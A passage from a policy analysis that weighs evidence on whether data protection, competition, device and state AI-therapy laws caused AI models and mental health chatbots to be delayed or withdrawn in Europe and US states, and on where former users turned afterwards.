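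Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, though they released several other models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. GovAI offers two explanations. The companies may have matured, with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, or European regulators may have made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models. Regulators who publish guidance early would deserve credit only under the second explanation, because the companies would have matured without them. The trend alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

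### Which law, and how sure anyone can be

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. It seemed to hold back image, audio and video models more than text models. Study co-author John Lidiard said the barrier was "primarily the GDPR" in a statement quoted in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

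The researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification, since the two markets have broadly similar data protection law. That is plausible, and it suggests that uncertainty can affect a firm's decision as much as the text of the law does. But the EU also differs from the UK in its languages and its other digital laws, so the four-percentage-point gap doesn't measure the effect of enforcement alone.

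The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but this is weak support for the Act. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they cover only the last ten months of the data. Enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, so a company that ignored the duties before then risked little. The data show at most that unenforced duties did not keep public models out of Europe in early 2026.

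Companies' stated reasons may also be unreliable. A company that wants a law weakened has a motive to blame it for a delay, and Meta, which has the highest rate, has campaigned loudly against European AI regulation. A company that wants good relations with a regulator may keep quiet, which would make the count too low. Regulation would still account for most of the 68 cases unless the researchers had misjudged at least 22 of the 56 they attributed to it. That many errors seems unlikely, but the sources for many cases will be statements by the same few press offices, so the errors could all be in the same direction.

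The bigger limitation for someone drafting a safety rule is that most of these delays concern privacy law. They show that companies will hold a product back when they are unsure whether they may use people's data, but they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a compulsory safety test.

The dataset also covers only four companies, and it leaves out the products and features that companies build on the models. It therefore omits OpenAI's decision to hold ChatGPT Health back from Europe and OpenEvidence's exit. Europeans could still have missed quite a lot in early 2026, even though no public model in the dataset came late. Apple's assistant is the best-documented example of such a product.

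### Siri AI on the laptop and the phone

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and announced that EU users would not get it on the iPhone or iPad. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for very large platforms. The DMA requires Apple to let other companies use the same iPhone operating system features as its own services do. Apple argued that the regulators' interpretation would require it to let any AI assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act inside other apps, even though attackers can hijack such systems. Apple had proposed an intermediary to control that access, to be introduced gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission rejected the proposal.

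Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, however, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to an Associated Press story carried by AJC (2026). He said rival assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* likewise says the duty to open up features doesn't prohibit a gatekeeper from launching anything.

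Apple's own plans offer a better test than either statement. EU users were to get Siri AI on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems are not gatekeeper platforms, as Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, pointed out. A customer in Lyon would therefore have the assistant on a laptop and not on a phone. The company, the customer, the language, the GDPR and the AI Act are the same in both cases, so none of them explains the difference well. The DMA does. (The Apple Watch also goes without, but only because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI, so a rule can remove a product that it doesn't cover.)

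Both sides are partly right. The DMA is very probably the reason that Siri AI is missing from EU iPhones, but Apple could still have launched it by meeting the duty. Regnier compared the law to a speed limit that the police apply to everyone. That comparison also supports Apple's side, because a speed limit makes people arrive later even though it doesn't forbid the journey.

The laptop comparison can't show how much of the downside for Apple is danger to users and how much is losing an advantage over rivals. Android may help separate the two. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, reported that the Commission expected to decide by 27 July 2026 on measures requiring Google's parent company to make Android work with other firms' AI services. If Google can do this without many phones being hijacked, Apple's safety argument will look much weaker.

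Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, and the launch was still blocked the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). Apple released its new operating systems on 14 September. By 29 September, Apple's newsroom had listed no EU launch of Siri AI for the iPhone.

Apple had already cited the DMA in June 2024, when it held back Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, from EU iPhones and iPads. American iPhones received the features at the end of October 2024 and EU ones at the end of March 2025. But the March update also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. For an iPhone owner in Dublin, or one in Berlin happy to use the features in English, the DMA plausibly caused a five-month delay. Someone who wanted them in German would have waited until March anyway,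 unless the dispute also slowed the translation. A dataset that records one delay with one main cause cannot show this difference.

The DMA's text did not change between the two dates. Apple may have found a way to comply, been reassured by talks with regulators, or faced a smaller risk than it first suggested. This history is a reason to treat "no timeline" in 2026 as a bargaining position as well as a forecast.

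### Meta's assistant and its licence terms

Meta's AI assistant, Meta AI, is a clearer case of data protection law delaying a launch, at least at first. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to postpone training its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb had just filed complaints in eleven European countries. Meta agreed and said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience".

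Meta postponed the launch immediately after the regulator's request, which fits the GDPR as the cause. In March 2025, Meta launched a text-only version in the EU that it said it had not trained on EU users' data, so that data was not essential to a launch. The GDPR still explains why Meta couldn't launch the product it wanted in June 2024, but some of the nine-month delay came from Meta's preference for a better product over an earlier one. In the UK, Meta resumed its training plans after talks with the data protection regulator and launched the assistant in October 2024, five months before the EU launch.

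Consumer and privacy groups dispute that such a wait is a loss. They argue that if a product can operate only by breaking the law, the law is meant to keep it off the market, and the company can end the wait by changing the product. Noyb replied that Meta could simply ask people for consent. This argument is strong where the breach is clear. For example, the absence of a chatbot with a fake therapy licence should not count as a loss to consumers.

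In Meta's case, it was unclear whether there was a breach. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on public posts. The court found no breach in its preliminary review and refused an interim order, and Meta began the training later that month. If the court was right, Europeans had waited for something lawful. But the Irish regulator listed improvements that Meta had made to its plans, including clearer notices and an easier form for people who wanted to object. An assessor has to count both the months without the product and the improvements that resulted from the delay.

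A company can also withhold a model through its licence, without blocking anybody's access to a website. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of models that developers can download, under terms that barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the models that read images. They could still use the text-only models, as well as finished products that someone else had built on the image models. The restriction therefore moved development abroad more than it kept the image models away from European users. A software firm in Munich, for example, could not build a tool for reading medical forms on those models, but under Meta's terms a firm in Boston could build it and sell it to a clinic in Munich.

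British developers got both kinds of model. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and has also enforced data protection law more gently, so either difference could explain the contrast with the EU. The split between text and images points more clearly to data protection. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't single out images, but Meta holds an enormous store of its users' photographs, and training on those raises the questions that the Irish regulator had asked about. Meta had also told Axios that July that its problem was the GDPR and not the AI Act. Its stated reason matches the pattern of the launch, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

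### Launches withheld since August 2026

Because of the AI Act's enforcement date, launches after August 2026 are the most relevant for testing whether the Act affects releases. Two prominent missing launches fall in that period, but neither provides much evidence either way.

The first is Siri AI, which Apple announced in June. Apple attributed its missing or late launch to a different law. The second is Gemini Spark, a Google product that carries out tasks on the web for subscribers. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 September Google was blocking it, without giving a reason, in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

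The countries left out of the launch are a weak clue to the cause. Neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies in the UK or Switzerland, so if one of those laws were the obstacle, Google could have launched there. The EU, the UK and Switzerland do all have strict data protection laws, and a tool that logs into websites for its users handles a lot of personal data. But companies often treat Europe as one sales region, and Google may just be testing the product at home first. Google has not stated a reason, and there is no comparison product that differs in only one respect, so a dataset should record the cause as "unknown".

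A search for withheld launches is also biased, because journalists write about products that don't arrive. Models released in the EU and the US on the same day after August are equally good evidence about the AI Act, and anyone updating the GovAI figures would need to count them too.

### When a government order does the work

The clearest withdrawal of 2026 resulted from US export controls, not European law. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used those controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The restriction concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone, saying that it could not reliably comply otherwise, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal, *OpenAI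 restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

The withdrawal is easy to attribute here because the government named the company and the models, the withdrawal followed immediately, and access returned 19 days later when the dispute was over. A chip shortage or missing translation would not explain that sequence. The cause was similarly clear with Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT. The effects of general laws such as the GDPR are rarely as easy to trace, because thousands of companies respond to them at different times and for mixed reasons.

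The episode also shows how a narrow rule can have a wide effect. The order was about foreigners, but a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign has to either break the rule or cut off Americans too. A state ban on a product for minors could have a similar effect if the company has no reliable way to check ages.

Anthropic's June withdrawal also shows a limit of GovAI's method, which measures European delays against the US. American users lost the same models at the same time, so the comparison would show no gap. It would show one for OpenAI's release later that month, which OpenAI limited to the US, and a careless reader might blame EU rules for that gap when the decision came from the US government. GovAI did note the Anthropic withdrawal and suggested that US national security concerns might now be the greater barrier to European access.

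### Beyond the four companies

Claims about regulation and innovation in Europe often rest on broader evidence than launch dates, and some of it is poorly suited to showing whether a rule caused a missing or late launch. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, has surveyed small technology firms about delays they attribute to European rules. These firms know when their own products came out, but they can only guess why a large developer withheld a model from them. Bloomberg also reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding, and Apple is a party to the DMA dispute that such a survey might help decide. The survey answers are useful as a list of complaints to check.

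By contrast, a paper from the London School of Economics attributes only about 2 percent of the research gap between the EU and the US to the strictness of regulation. Defenders of strict rules can fairly cite it against the claim that regulation is why Europe lags in research. But it doesn't show that rules have little effect on launches, because a company can do all its research in the US and still decide not to sell the result in the EU.

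The closest large study of products leaving a market is an older one on phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they also estimated that the GDPR reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

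The fall in the number of apps is better supported than the estimated loss to consumers. The economists could observe the fall, but the GDPR hit the whole store at once, so they had no unaffected apps for comparison and had to rely on timing. A clean-up by Google in the same months could produce much the same pattern. The estimated loss also depends on a model that assumes developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Under that assumption, halving the number of attempts removes many future hits. The loss would be smaller if developers can predict success, because the apps that disappear would mostly be ones that would have failed anyway. The estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy.

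Even so, the app study covers firms that the GovAI dataset doesn't. The four big developers can absorb a fixed compliance cost, so they tend to delay launches rather than cancel them, and most of their models did arrive. A developer with one small app is more likely to give up altogether. Companies that make a single therapy or clinical tool are closer to that developer than to Google, so a delay rate of 11 percent is probably a poor guide to how many of them will stay.

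## Which health and therapy products withdrew, and why

Six products built for therapy or clinical work left at least one market between June 2025 and April 2026: Woebot, Ash, Yara, OpenEvidence, Earkick and Youper. OpenAI also held ChatGPT Health back from Europe. The company is often the only source for its reasons. Two of the companies used their withdrawal notices to recruit users to campaign against the rules.

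### Woebot

Woebot held typed conversations with people about anxiety and similar problems, using methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The app was free and had reached 1.5 million people, according to the blog post *The Woebot Obituary*. Its maker announced the closure in April 2025 without giving a public reason, as Refractor's *Therapy shock* noted at the time. The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of FDA authorisation only after the app had closed. She also complained that the FDA had never explained how developers should test a product built on a large language model, as Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*.

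The FDA didn't order Woebot Health to close its free app, which had run for eight years without authorisation. In 2022 the agency said it would not enforce device rules against some psychiatric software it considered lower-risk. By August 2025 it had taken no action against any mental health chatbot, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Woebot Health did need authorisation to sell WB001, an eight-week programme for postpartum depression. The FDA had given WB001 a "breakthrough" designation in 2021, which brings a developer closer contact with the agency but doesn't permit a sale. The requirement therefore blocked WB001, but the free app could probably have continued.

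Wysa, a rival chatbot, was subject to the same federal rules and also had a breakthrough designation but no authorisation. The other company closed its app, but Wysa's consumer app was still open in 2026, with more than 6 million reported users. Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

Still, the obstacle Darcy described was real. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. In December 2025 the agency cleared its first device with a language model that talks to patients, a diabetes app in which a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose and the model only handles the conversation. A therapy developer can't separate treatment from conversation as neatly, because in therapy the conversation is the treatment. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health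 Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes a meeting where the FDA's advisers discussed what evidence the developer of such a chatbot should provide, but it took place in November 2025, more than four months after Woebot closed.

Money and competition are the other plausible reasons. Woebot Health raised $90 million in 2021 and $9.5 million a year later, and HLTH lists no later round. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, could talk freely about anything and made older kinds of chatbot look dated. Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product that would avoid FDA oversight. This is consistent with the FDA having been the obstacle, but a founder might do the same if the old app earned too little to keep. Founders may also find it easier to blame a regulator than to say that customers preferred a rival. The need for authorisation probably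 damaged Woebot's plan for making money, but the evidence doesn't show that the company would otherwise have kept the app.

### Ash in Illinois

The evidence that a law caused the withdrawal is much stronger for Ash's exit from Illinois. The governor signed the ban on AI therapy on 1 August 2025, and Axios reported that by 6 August Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, was refusing new users in the state. The company continued to offer Ash elsewhere in the United States, where the app and its competitors were the same, so a weak product or a rival like ChatGPT can't explain why only Illinois lost it.

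Slingshot AI's explanation for withdrawing Ash from Illinois changed within two months. Rinehart (2025) reports in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* that the company first told users Illinois was "currently figuring out how to set policies" for services like Ash. Shastri found that by October the company was blaming "misguided legislation" and urging people to email their legislators. The statute had not changed, but the company now described it as a settled ban rather than an unsettled law. The second explanation is more convincing, because a company that advertises an AI "designed for therapy" has little room to operate in a state that reserves therapy for licensed people.

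The Illinois licensing department, IDFPR, announced that the state's ban on AI therapy would protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and protect the jobs of behavioural health workers. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*, Mario Treto, who runs the department, declined to discuss specific cases. Slingshot AI therefore withdrew Ash based on its own reading of the law, before any official had said publicly that Ash was illegal. Rinehart treats the statement about jobs as a sign of economic protectionism. A law with both aims can protect therapists' jobs while doing little for patients, so Ash's withdrawal doesn't by itself show that patients are safer.

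Some apps left, but Earkick stayed open under the same law. Sara Gerke told IGPA that the exits showed the law was having an effect, but she doubted that a maximum fine of $10,000 would deter companies.

### Seven state bans and their enforcement

On 10 November 2026, Ruder counted seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, Moen (2026), who writes for the maker of a wellbeing app, counted six states with laws aimed at such products. Five states are on both lists. Moen also included Utah, which permits mental health chatbots under conditions. Colorado and Maine are missing from Moen's list, which covers only laws Moen could read in an official text.

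The count also depends on the definition of a ban. Moen reads the laws of Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont as prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Tennessee's law is a single sentence on advertising, so a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a qualified professional can stay available. California has no ban because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its AI psychotherapy bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

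Nevada's wording matters most to developers choosing between purpose-built and general-purpose tools. Its law covers systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. A chatbot built around therapy methods almost always fits that description, but the maker of a general assistant can argue that it programmed the system for general use.

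No state appears to have announced a fine under its therapy ban by November 2026, although a case that ended quietly might never become public. In Illinois, Treto's department waits for complaints and handles them through its existing process for unlicensed practitioners. Waiting for complaints may produce few cases, since people who like an app have little reason to report it. Tennessee's law, which took effect in July 2026, may produce more because it lets individuals sue.

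Officials have been more active under older laws. Pennsylvania has brought a medical licensing suit against Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, and is seeking a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. By October 2026 Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy proceedings, and 40 attorneys general had asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These cases show that a state can pursue a chatbot provider without a therapy ban. Slingshot AI withdrew from Illinois over a penalty that the state, as far as outsiders can tell, has not imposed on anyone.

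### Ash in the UK

Slingshot AI brought Ash to the UK in July 2025 and withdrew it in January 2026. The fullest timeline is in conference slides by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health. She presents the case as "regulatory ambiguity" and says it involved no safety failure. According to the slides, the company spent months talking to regulators before it left. Its chief executive told users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours".

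Aguilar (2026) writes in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT* that Americans can argue about which mental health apps need FDA oversight, but the UK leaves "little wiggle room" for a product whose maker says it is for wellness and therefore not a device. If that is right, Slingshot AI may have known well enough what the rules required, and the pathway it couldn't find may have been one that let its app, Ash, remain a wellbeing product. The company had also made its position harder by advertising Ash as an AI designed for therapy.

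The MHRA could clarify whether it told Slingshot AI that Ash was a medical device, but it has published no account of its dealings with the company. If the agency did say so, the withdrawal was close to obeying an order. If it only declined to give an answer, Slingshot AI made a business decision under uncertainty.

The MHRA's published material is general. On 29 January, a week after news of the withdrawal, it was offering the public advice on choosing mental health apps (Law, 2026, *New MHRA resources prompt clarity on use of digital mental health tools*). In June the MHRA (2026) said that its digital mental health programme was moving from studying current practice to implementation, with more attention to AI. By August it had updated its guidance, and Arnold & Porter thought the new version made it clearer which products count as medical devices. This gives some support to Slingshot AI,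 since regulators seldom clarify rules that are already well understood.

Ash probably withdrew from the UK because of some kind of rule. It left after only six months, following talks with regulators, and continued operating in the United States. But this explanation relies on the company's account, and nobody outside the company knows how many paying customers it had in Britain. General chatbots stayed available, and *Generic AI or Nothing* surveyed 393 former UK users about where they went.

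### OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health

OpenEvidence says about 40 percent of US doctors use its medical search tool on an average day, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware. When the company withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026, it cited "mounting regulatory uncertainty" over several rules but named only the EU AI Act, according to hlrnet's *OpenEvidence*. In the same notice, it invited users to make their voices heard.

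The AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the UK and its high-risk duties for medical products had not yet taken effect in the EU in April 2026. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's editor suggested that British guidance had followed the Act's approach, but guidance doesn't carry the Act's penalties. Medical device law is a more likely explanation, since both markets already had it and it is hard to argue that a tool offering doctors decision support has no medical purpose.

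Cost alone is also a poor explanation for OpenEvidence's exit. The company had raised $735 million in about a year and was valued at $12 billion, as Aguilar reported in January, so it could have paid for a European certification. But it earns its money from advertising, and Telehealth and Telecare Aware expected the exit to do little harm to its growth. A company in that position may leave a market because the extra revenue isn't worth the legal work.

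At least one competitor, Synduct's DR.INFO, appears to have met the requirements. It was still available in the EU and the UK as a certified medical device, according to iatroX, a vendor's comparison page. That is a weak source, and the products may differ in ways that matter to a regulator. If it is accurate, though, the European rules were demanding, but this kind of tool could meet them. Neither the European Commission nor the MHRA has given its own account of why OpenEvidence left.

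In Pye's report of mid-January 2026, OpenAI cited additional compliance measures for ChatGPT Health but named no law. Europeans could still use ordinary ChatGPT, so language, computing power and a general reluctance to sell in Europe are poor explanations for the delay. Unlike ordinary ChatGPT, the health feature connects to medical records. Device law and the stricter data protection rules for health information could each have caused the delay, and OpenAI's wording fits either. OpenAI may also have wanted to try the feature at home first. The January statement is evidence of a late launch, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had decided to keep the feature out of Europe.

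### Earkick and Youper

Two mental health chatbots disappeared from app stores in April 2026: Earkick from Apple's, and Youper from both Apple's and Google's around 27 April. Neither company gave a public explanation. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. Common Sense Media was testing both apps for safety at the time, and Youper disappeared shortly after the testers sent preliminary findings to all five companies in the study.

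The timing makes the test a more likely trigger than any state ban. None of the laws in Moen's table took effect that April, and Earkick had stayed available in Illinois for eight months under the ban there. A firm responding to a state law would also be more likely to block that state than to leave a whole app store. But Wysa's maker received preliminary findings too and kept its app available, so bad findings don't always lead to an exit. Either company might have run short of money.

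It is unclear whether the developers or the app stores removed the apps. If Apple or Google did, the developers did not choose to withdraw them. Common Sense Media found that Youper's maker intended it for adults, but the App Store rated it suitable from age nine. A store might act on such a mismatch. The effect on users is also uncertain. An app that leaves a store can keep working on phones that already have it, and companies' user totals often include people who stopped using the app years ago.

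### Yara

Joe Braidwood said he closed Yara because he thought it was dangerous. He had started the company with a clinical psychologist, Richard Stott, and its free chatbot offered emotional support. By November 2025, Braidwood had concluded that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis wrote to it. He told Lazzaro that nothing alarming had happened with Yara itself. The last thing that prompted him to close it was OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

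Yara had run out of money in July, but Braidwood said that an investment fund was interested and that he had been reluctant to pitch to it while he had concerns about safety. If so, those concerns helped cause the shortage of money. Only Braidwood's word supports this account, which is more flattering to him than a simple lack of money and may also help the company he has since started, which works on transparency in AI safety.

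The Illinois ban made fundraising harder, but it also seems to have prompted safety work at a company that could have ignored it. After the ban passed, the team wrote its own definition of a crisis, inspired partly by the new law, and gave the chatbot two modes, one for emotional support and one that tried to move people quickly towards human help. Braidwood later released the mode-switching software for others to use, along with templates for putting stricter limits on popular chatbots. Those chatbots stayed on the market when Yara closed, and many of Yara's potential users were already relying on them.

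### How strong the evidence is

| Case | Evidence that a rule was decisive | Who has explained the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, Illinois | Strong: the app closed to new users within days of the ban and stayed open elsewhere | The company; the state has explained only the law |
| Ash, UK | Fairly strong: months of talks with regulators came first, and the US app continued | The company |
| ChatGPT Health, EU and UK | Moderate: ordinary ChatGPT stayed available, but no law was named | The company |
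| OpenEvidence, EU and UK | Moderate: both markets closed together, but the one law named doesn't apply in the UK | The company |
| Woebot | Weak to moderate: authorisation blocked a new product, while competition and funding also hurt | The founder |
| Yara | Weak: the ban was one burden on a firm that had safety doubts and no money | The founder |
| Earkick and Youper | None | Nobody |

The ranking concerns the causes of the exits, not their impact. Woebot's closure affected users everywhere and Ash's first exit affected only one state, but the cause is harder to establish for Woebot. The list also can't show how often strict rules drive firms out, because it includes only products that left. Estimating that rate would require tracking every therapy app available in Illinois in July 2025 to see which were still there a year later.

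### Strict rules and unclear ones

Slingshot AI, OpenEvidence and Darcy all complained of regulatory uncertainty. Regulators should take that complaint seriously, because clearer guidance can be easy to provide and needn't lower any safety standard. But a firm also has a reason to call a clear but strict rule unclear, because blaming uncertainty sounds better to users than admitting that it lacks the evidence the law requires.

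Uncertainty caused a withdrawal if the product would return once the regulator fully explained its requirements without changing them. Ash would probably still stay out of Illinois, since a clear reading of the law would most likely confirm that an AI marketed for therapy can't operate there without a licensed professional. That withdrawal results from the strictness of the rule, and the state can reverse it only by allowing something it now forbids.

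FDA guidance on testing language models would have helped Woebot, but it would not have solved the cost of authorisation, which Darcy said was already a problem before the company tried to add a language model.

The MHRA has since updated its guidance, which comes close to testing why Ash left the UK. If uncertainty drove it out, the guidance should let Slingshot AI either bring the app back as a wellbeing product or seek approval for it as a device. If the company now understands the requirements and still stays away, the cost of meeting them is the more likely explanation. The MHRA could also ask Slingshot AI for permission to publish the company's questions and the agency's answers.

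## Where users go after a withdrawal

Critics of strict rules say that users of a withdrawn tool end up somewhere worse, but hardly anyone has measured where they go. One survey has asked former users of a withdrawn AI wellbeing app where they went. Economists have tracked people much more closely after they lost access to other online services, including ChatGPT in Italy and adult websites in the United States.

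### The British survey

*Generic AI or Nothing* surveyed 393 UK adults who had used a purpose-built wellbeing app in the 90 days before it left the British market in January 2026. Since then, 27 percent said their main source of mental health support had been general-purpose AI, 26 percent said they had no support, and 13 percent said they had moved to professional care. The other 34 percent relied on something else, possibly friends, family or another app. Sixty percent said their access to support had worsened.

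For mental health support, 157 respondents (40 percent) used general-purpose AI, more than named it as their main source. They did so mostly for practical reasons, with 78 percent citing instant access and 74 percent citing cost. In written comments, former users described general-purpose AI as inferior to the app they had lost. Many seem to have settled for a tool they liked less because it was cheap and immediately available. A ban doesn't change therapists' waiting times or fees, so a regulator who wants these people to see a therapist instead has to address both.

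Of the people who had not sought support since the withdrawal, 81 percent said their access was worse, which suggests that most of them felt the loss. Some may have stopped needing help, since the app was meant for everyday difficulties such as stress, grief and relationship conflict.

The 13 percent in professional care might grow with time. Britain has long waits for mental health services, and a survey soon after the withdrawal would miss people still waiting for a therapist. Some of them will get worse while they wait. In a survey by the charity Mind, a third of respondents said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited for help from a GP or a charity (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, *The Big Mental Health Report 2026*, 2026).

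All these figures depend on who chose to answer, and people who miss an app are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about losing it. If, hypothetically, the 393 came from 4,000 people invited, and only 10 percent of those who didn't respond now relied mainly on general-purpose AI, the true share would be about 12 percent instead of 27. Other research on the therapy chatbot Ash shows that people who complete questionnaires can differ from other users. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users who completed questionnaires inside the app. This group was more active than a random sample of Ash users, and half of its members used the app on at least 19 of the first 28 days.

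The British survey's abstract names neither the app nor a funder. The app is almost certainly Ash, which Slingshot AI withdrew from the UK that month, as Aguilar reported. Researchers would struggle to find several hundred recent users without the company's help, and Slingshot AI has been closely involved in other studies of its users. Two of the four researchers on the Van Swearingen study work for the company, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed payments or funding from several organisations, including Slingshot AI. Two employees also worked on Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, which recruited people by emailing a list of known Ash users and entering them in a $500 lottery.

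The British survey concludes that regulators should consider what people use instead, which is close to the argument Slingshot AI made to the Illinois users it turned away. Anyone citing the survey in support of a rule change should first read its declaration of interests, and until then treat it as evidence from an interested party. The percentages may still be right, but the possible conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the survey.

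### How many people were using general chatbots anyway

The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many respondents would have used ChatGPT for support if the app had stayed, and that number could be large. In November 2025, two months before the withdrawal, 37 percent of UK adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. That is close to the 40 percent among the app's former users. Taken at face value, these figures mean that losing the app might have added almost nobody to the group that confides in general chatbots.

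Polls on how many people use AI for mental health support differ widely, mainly because they ask different questions. The insurer AXA (2026) found that 46 percent of its UK respondents turn to AI for this support, while 18 percent of those in Mind's survey had used a chatbot for it in the past year. Narrower questions produce even lower figures. King's Health Partners (2026), a London partnership of hospitals and a university, found that 10 percent of the public had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional. In a September survey by Ipsos (2025), 9 percent said they had used AI as they would use a therapist or counsellor. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would probably be counted in AXA's figure but not in Ipsos's.

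The gap is even wider for teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* found that a quarter of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. But *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reported on research that put the figure for adolescents in England at nearly 3 percent and found that chatbots added to other sources of help more than they replaced them. American figures vary too. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reported that 53.6 percent of 507 adults surveyed for George Mason University used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) cited a survey in which about 13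 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

The most useful polls on displacement ask what people used AI instead of, but even these require respondents to guess what they would otherwise have done. Someone who says they used ChatGPT instead of a therapist might not have called a therapist anyway.

People in distress are more likely to use AI for mental health support, so comparing app users with the general public makes the displacement argument look stronger than it is. In the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of 2,020 students had used generative AI for this purpose in the previous six months, compared with more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative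 AI used it for emotional support or similar help, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. People who install a therapy app are likely to be comfortable with AI and more distressed than average, so well over 37 percent of them may have been using a general chatbot for support before they lost the app.

Former users could still have shifted a lot of their time to ChatGPT, even if few of them were new to it. Someone who had spent an hour a day with Ash and ten minutes a week with ChatGPT might now spend that hour with ChatGPT. A survey that covers only which tools people use would show no change. The share who named general-purpose AI as their main source, 27 percent, is a better measure of this shift, but some of them may have preferred it all along.

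The reasons people give for using general chatbots would also outlast a ban. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a four-week diary to study 18 Americans who used such tools for emotional support. They point to shortages of providers, poor insurance cover, isolation and the stigma of seeking formal help. The Ash users whom Stamatis and colleagues studied had similar reasons for avoiding or disliking therapy, although 74 percent of them had seen a mental health professional. These people already knew how to find a therapist, so a referral message from a departing app would tell them little.

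In September 2025, Verasight's *Most who use AI for mental health wouldn't be very upset* asked 353 American adults how they would feel if the AI assistant they used for mental health shut down permanently. About 16 percent said they would be very upset or devastated, and 25 percent said they would not be upset at all. Another 16 percent weren't sure or didn't use AI that way. Excluding them, about a fifth would be very upset or devastated. The question was hypothetical, and people are often bad at predicting their feelings, but the result helps balance comments from people who were upset enough to write them.

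### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Because the block was sudden and applied only in Italy, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere in Europe who still had access.

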